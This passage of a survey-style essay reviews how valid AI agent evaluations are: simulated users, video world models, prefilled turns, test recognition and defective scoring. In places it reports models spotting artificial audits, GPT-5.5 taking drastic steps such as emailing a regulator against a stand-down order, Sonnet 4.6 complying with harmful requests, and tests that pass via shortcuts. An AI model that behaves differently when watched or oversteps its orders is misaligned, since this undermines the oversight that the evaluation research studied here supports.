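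Later benchmarks report lower rates. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), annotators found a critical customer error in 4 of 194 conversations, or 2%. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a manual review found 4 of 312 simulated replies to be wrong, or 1.3%. The second rate is per reply, so it isn't comparable with the others. If a conversation had ten customer replies and the errors were independent, about 12% of conversations would contain at least one error.

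A simulated customer can also hide failures by making the agent's job too easy. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), a GPT-5.5 agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796, depending on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the episodes that the agent passed, the customer failed a separate check of its behaviour. The agent's score is a poor guide to these errors. The agent's pass rate fell by about 52 percentage points when the customer strayed from its goal, but barely changed with the most common type of customer error. On the telecom tasks, the agent scored 0.947 with each of two customer models, although one model scored 0.474 on the behaviour check and the other 0.737.

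Simulated customers don't have to be perfect, because real ones make mistakes too. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) compares simulated customers with human ones, using 483 conversations that people had with an airline or retail agent. One measure is the difference between the two groups in the share of failures caused by the user. By that standard, a confused simulated customer is valid in a test if real customers get confused in the same way and about as often.

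Kantharuban and Mueller also distinguish sounding human from producing the same successes and failures as a human. Their method, CUE, converts a recorded conversation into a list of numbers, then into written instructions on how to behave and write. A language model plays the customer using these instructions and example messages. They report that the agent's outcomes with these simulated customers are closer to its outcomes with people than under other persona methods. However, when they recreate a particular customer, CUE has already processed the whole original conversation, including the agent's side. They acknowledge that CUE's training reduces the information about the outcome but may not remove it, so some of the agreement could come from that information. Customers sampled without the target conversation avoid this problem.

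Running the test itself with people is slower, but the results are easier to interpret. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces the simulated customer with humans on 165 tasks and keeps the agent and scoring the same, so any difference in results must come from the customer or from chance.

### Video models in place of physics

A robot world model is a neural network that takes a camera image and a robot's movements and generates the images that should follow. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, ran policies inside such a model and used another model to judge from the video whether the robot had succeeded. This method ranked the policies correctly, and the generated arm movements closely matched real ones. Realistic contact with objects was much harder to generate, which is a serious weakness because a grasp's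 success depends on contact.

World models often make policies look better than they are. *DreamTrue* (2026) describes a baseline model that tended to show failed grasps as completed tasks. Its predictions followed the line

predicted success = 0.919 × actual success + 0.087

so a policy that really succeeds 10% of the time would appear to succeed about 18% of the time. Both models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) also tended to make tasks easier, although that comparison had only five real runs for each policy and task. If a world model turns a failure into a success, a search inside it will never flag that failure.

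*DreamTrue*'s own model cut the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points over 24 combinations of task, difficulty and policy, with an overall bias of only 0.42 points. There were 240 runs, presumably ten per combination, so the average error corresponds to 17 runs and the bias to one. The model must therefore have shown about nine successes too many in some combinations and eight too few in others. These errors nearly cancel in the total, but at least 17 of the individual verdicts are wrong. The model's success rates were compared with those from a coded simulator rather than a real robot.

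Many studies report the Pearson correlation, r, which measures how closely the predicted and real success rates fit a straight line. It is 1 for a perfect fit to any line that slopes upwards. Suppose three policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real runs, and in 60%, 70% and 80% of generated ones. Then r is 1, even though each policy fails only half as often in generated runs as in real ones. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes another common measure, which penalises a model for ranking a worse policy above a better one. The penalty here would be zero, because the model ranks all three policies correctly.

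The reported correlations are mostly high. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports r = 0.88 from 20 real runs per policy. With so few runs, a measured success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so even a perfect world model would not match it exactly. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), also supervising the model on the state raised the average correlation over four tasks from 0.60 to 0.89.

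*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports the closest match, r = 0.983 for six policies with 90 sessions each. But its world model received each policy's sequence of actions in advance, so the policy never had to respond to a generated image. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), the policy chooses each action based on the images the model has just generated. A wrong image can then change everything the policy does afterwards, as a wrong sensor reading would. A search for new failures would also work this way, so this setup is the more relevant test.

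World models therefore seem more useful for ranking policies than for confirming particular failures. A tester who wants to use one to confirm failures should repeat a random sample of both its predicted failures and predicted successes on the real robot.

### Turns that the model did not write

Tests of language models often begin partway through a conversation. The tester writes the opening exchanges, including replies attributed to the model, and lets the model continue. In a related technique called prefill, the tester writes the first words of a reply and the model finishes it. Either way, the model might never have produced the words attributed to it on its own.

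STARLA could treat consistency as a yes-or-no question because its policy was deterministic. A language model gives almost any text some probability, so consistency becomes the probability that it gives to the turns it did not write:

C = Π π(xₜ | everything before xₜ)

Here the xₜ are the tokens in those turns. As with any long episode, C is tiny even for typical text, so the tester has to compare it with its value for the model's own replies of similar length. But this comparison still doesn't separate wording from conduct, since a refusal in another model's style may be very improbable word for word even if the tested model would also have refused.

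I think measuring how often the model makes the same decision is more informative. Suppose the written opening has the model agree to falsify a report. The tester can delete that reply, have the model write its own 1,000 times, and count how often it agrees. If it never agrees, the true rate is probably below 0.3%. The test with the written reply can still show how the model behaves after such a reply, but the tester shouldn't present the agreement as the model's own choice.

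Openings taken from real conversations are more plausible. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two methods that use them. LURE replays a real agent session and adds a test prompt at the end. OpenAI's deployment simulations take the openings of real conversations, remove identifying details, and have a new model write the next reply. In these simulations, the new model suspects a test about as often as it does in real traffic.

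In both cases, an earlier model will usually have written the replies already in the conversation. This is a fair test if the new model will take over conversations in progress. If it will instead handle conversations from the start, its own replies would have led the user to write different messages, so its failure rate after another model's opening may differ from its failure rate after its own.

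### When the model recognises a test

A model under test may behave differently than it would in real use if it detects that the scenario is artificial, even though it writes every reply itself. Ahlqvist and colleagues study this in Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, simulates the user and the tools for the model under test. They cite earlier audits in which some models expressed suspicion in 17% to 21% of cases. In another study, models judged the audit transcript less realistic than a matching real one 95% of the time.

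Such an episode is consistent, but the model is responding to clues that it would not meet in real work. Petri's existing realism filter scores each of the auditor's messages and asks for a revision if the score is too low. Ahlqvist and colleagues propose a more thorough procedure:

1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool response.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises the draft and suggests how to make it more like real use.
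3. The auditor revises it, and another copy of the tested model picks the more realistic version.
4. The auditor repeats the criticism and revision, does the same with three other drafts, and uses the overall winner.

Realism was measured by giving the tested model an audit and a real transcript and asking which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the audit 26% of the time with the procedure, up from 10% without it. Gemini 3.5 Flash chose it 23% of the time, compared with 14% before. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rarely chose the audit even with the procedure (7% and 6% of the time, against 2% and 1% without it). A model that couldn't tell the difference would choose the audit about half the time, so a large gap remains.

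Part of the gap may come from the audits' subject matter, since few real conversations offer a chance to commit sabotage. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this by starting audits with the first message from 50 real coding sessions. Still, no single method got Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to choose the audit even 20% of the time, so much of the gap must come from the simulated surroundings. Running the model inside software programmers use, such as Claude Code, helped in a separate set of coding tests, but the improvement was statistically significant for only two of the five models.

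Greater realism changed which failures appeared. The score for worrying behaviour rose for three models and fell for GPT-5.5. Many of GPT-5.5's original failures were drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator, in scenarios with documented wrongdoing, a blunt order to stand down and nobody else to contact. The more realistic audits never combined these conditions. The original failures are still real, because the combination could occur in a real company, but they are rarer in use. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful requests more often when they were part of routine work.

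Realism and validity are different properties. An imitated tool can return a plausible result that the real tool never would, and real events can look contrived. Filtering for realism can also move a test away from its purpose. For GPT-5.5, a score for how well the audits followed their instructions fell from 0.88 to 0.73 with filtering. Letting the tested model judge its own test adds another risk, because the model could in principle steer the audit, although Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

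Using the extra computation for more attempts had the opposite effect. When the auditor could go back and try different approaches, the worst branch of each audit showed more worrying behaviour but was less realistic. Picking the worst branch also inflates the failure rate. If 5% of branches contain a failure and each audit has eight independent branches, about 34% of audits will contain at least one failure.

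### Validating a test before using it

A language model can write an environment as code instead of playing it. The code may be wrong, but people can inspect and correct it. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates tests for agents this way. Each test has an environment, an instruction, a checker that decides whether the agent succeeded, and a reference solution. A test is accepted only if the reference solution passes, doing nothing fails, and a reviewing model finds no defect in the instruction or the checker.

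Running the reference solution shows that the task is solvable, at least according to the checker, but it isn't enough to validate the test. Of 1,451 attempts to build a test, 349 failed the execution checks. The reviewer then rejected 638 of the remaining 1,102 (58%). The most common defect, in 565 attempts, was a shortcut that earned a pass without the intended work. In 255 attempts the checker imposed a requirement missing from the instruction, a flaw that OpenAI's engineers also found in SWE-bench Verified.

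The reviewer uses the same model as the builder, GPT-5.6 Sol, so it may miss the same problems. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 randomly chosen environments by hand. One had a wrong expected answer, and six had a wrong expected answer or an ambiguous output format. Because the sample is so small, the true share of environments with one of these defects could be between about 12% and 54%. A defect doesn't always cause a failure, and an automatic classification attributed only 5% of 940 failures to formatting or to the software around the model.

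They also test whether a failure recurs in new tasks that preserve its suspected cause. They tested 94 explanations on at least three such tasks each. The failure never recurred for 48 of the explanations, and it recurred in at least two-thirds of the tasks for 20. If a failure never recurs, its explanation may be wrong or may apply only to the original task, so the result doesn't prove that the original failure was false.

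Mistakes can also enter after the run, during scoring. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports an example in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. To work out the correct result, τ-bench's scoring function resets the customer database, carries out the reference solution, and leaves the database in that state. This does no harm in τ-bench's own software. But Chen's software scored each episode again, so it checked the reference solution's database instead of the agent's. As a result, an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye could pass the database check.

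Chen corrected the results of 4,320 episodes by replaying the recorded tool calls on clean databases. The overall success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, making the failure rate about six times the original, and the agent that had ranked first dropped to third. This correction was possible because τ-bench's tools are code. The replay returned all 33,402 recorded tool responses unchanged, which would not be guaranteed if a language model simulated the tools.

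Chen recommends testing the scoring function by checking that scoring an episode does not change the final state, that doing nothing fails, and that the reference solution passes. To test eight such checks, Chen planted faults in scoring functions. The checks caught 54 of the 57 faults that had a detectable effect, but they may do less well on unfamiliar faults because Chen designed the ones in the test.

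Language models can also write the scoring rules. *MANGO* (Valle, Ali and colleagues, 2026) generates rules that check each step of a robot's task, such as opening a fridge, picking up a bottle and placing it inside. The handwritten rules in two coded simulators check only the final state. The generated and handwritten rules gave the same result on 91% of 2,814 executions. Marking every execution as a failure would have matched the handwritten rules on 63%. The 91% excludes generated rules that the simulator couldn't run.

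Valle and colleagues inspected all 263 disagreements and found that the generated rules were not always at fault. In 48 cases, the robot put an object in a container and unrealistic physics made it bounce out, so the handwritten rule recorded a failure that would not have happened in the real world. In other cases, the robot left a bottle outside a cabinet and the closing door happened to push it in. The handwritten rule counted this as a success, but the step-by-step rule did not. Valle and colleagues report 48 disagreements of this kind too, though their figures for the individual tasks add up to only 25.

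Agreement between the two sets of rules doesn't prove that a verdict is correct, because both depend on the same simulator. Before the final comparison, Valle and colleagues had to correct two of the simulator's functions. One measured height from the floor, so it treated objects resting on a table as if the robot had lifted them. After the corrections, the rules identified the step that went wrong in 78% of the failures the researchers checked against video, up from 50%.
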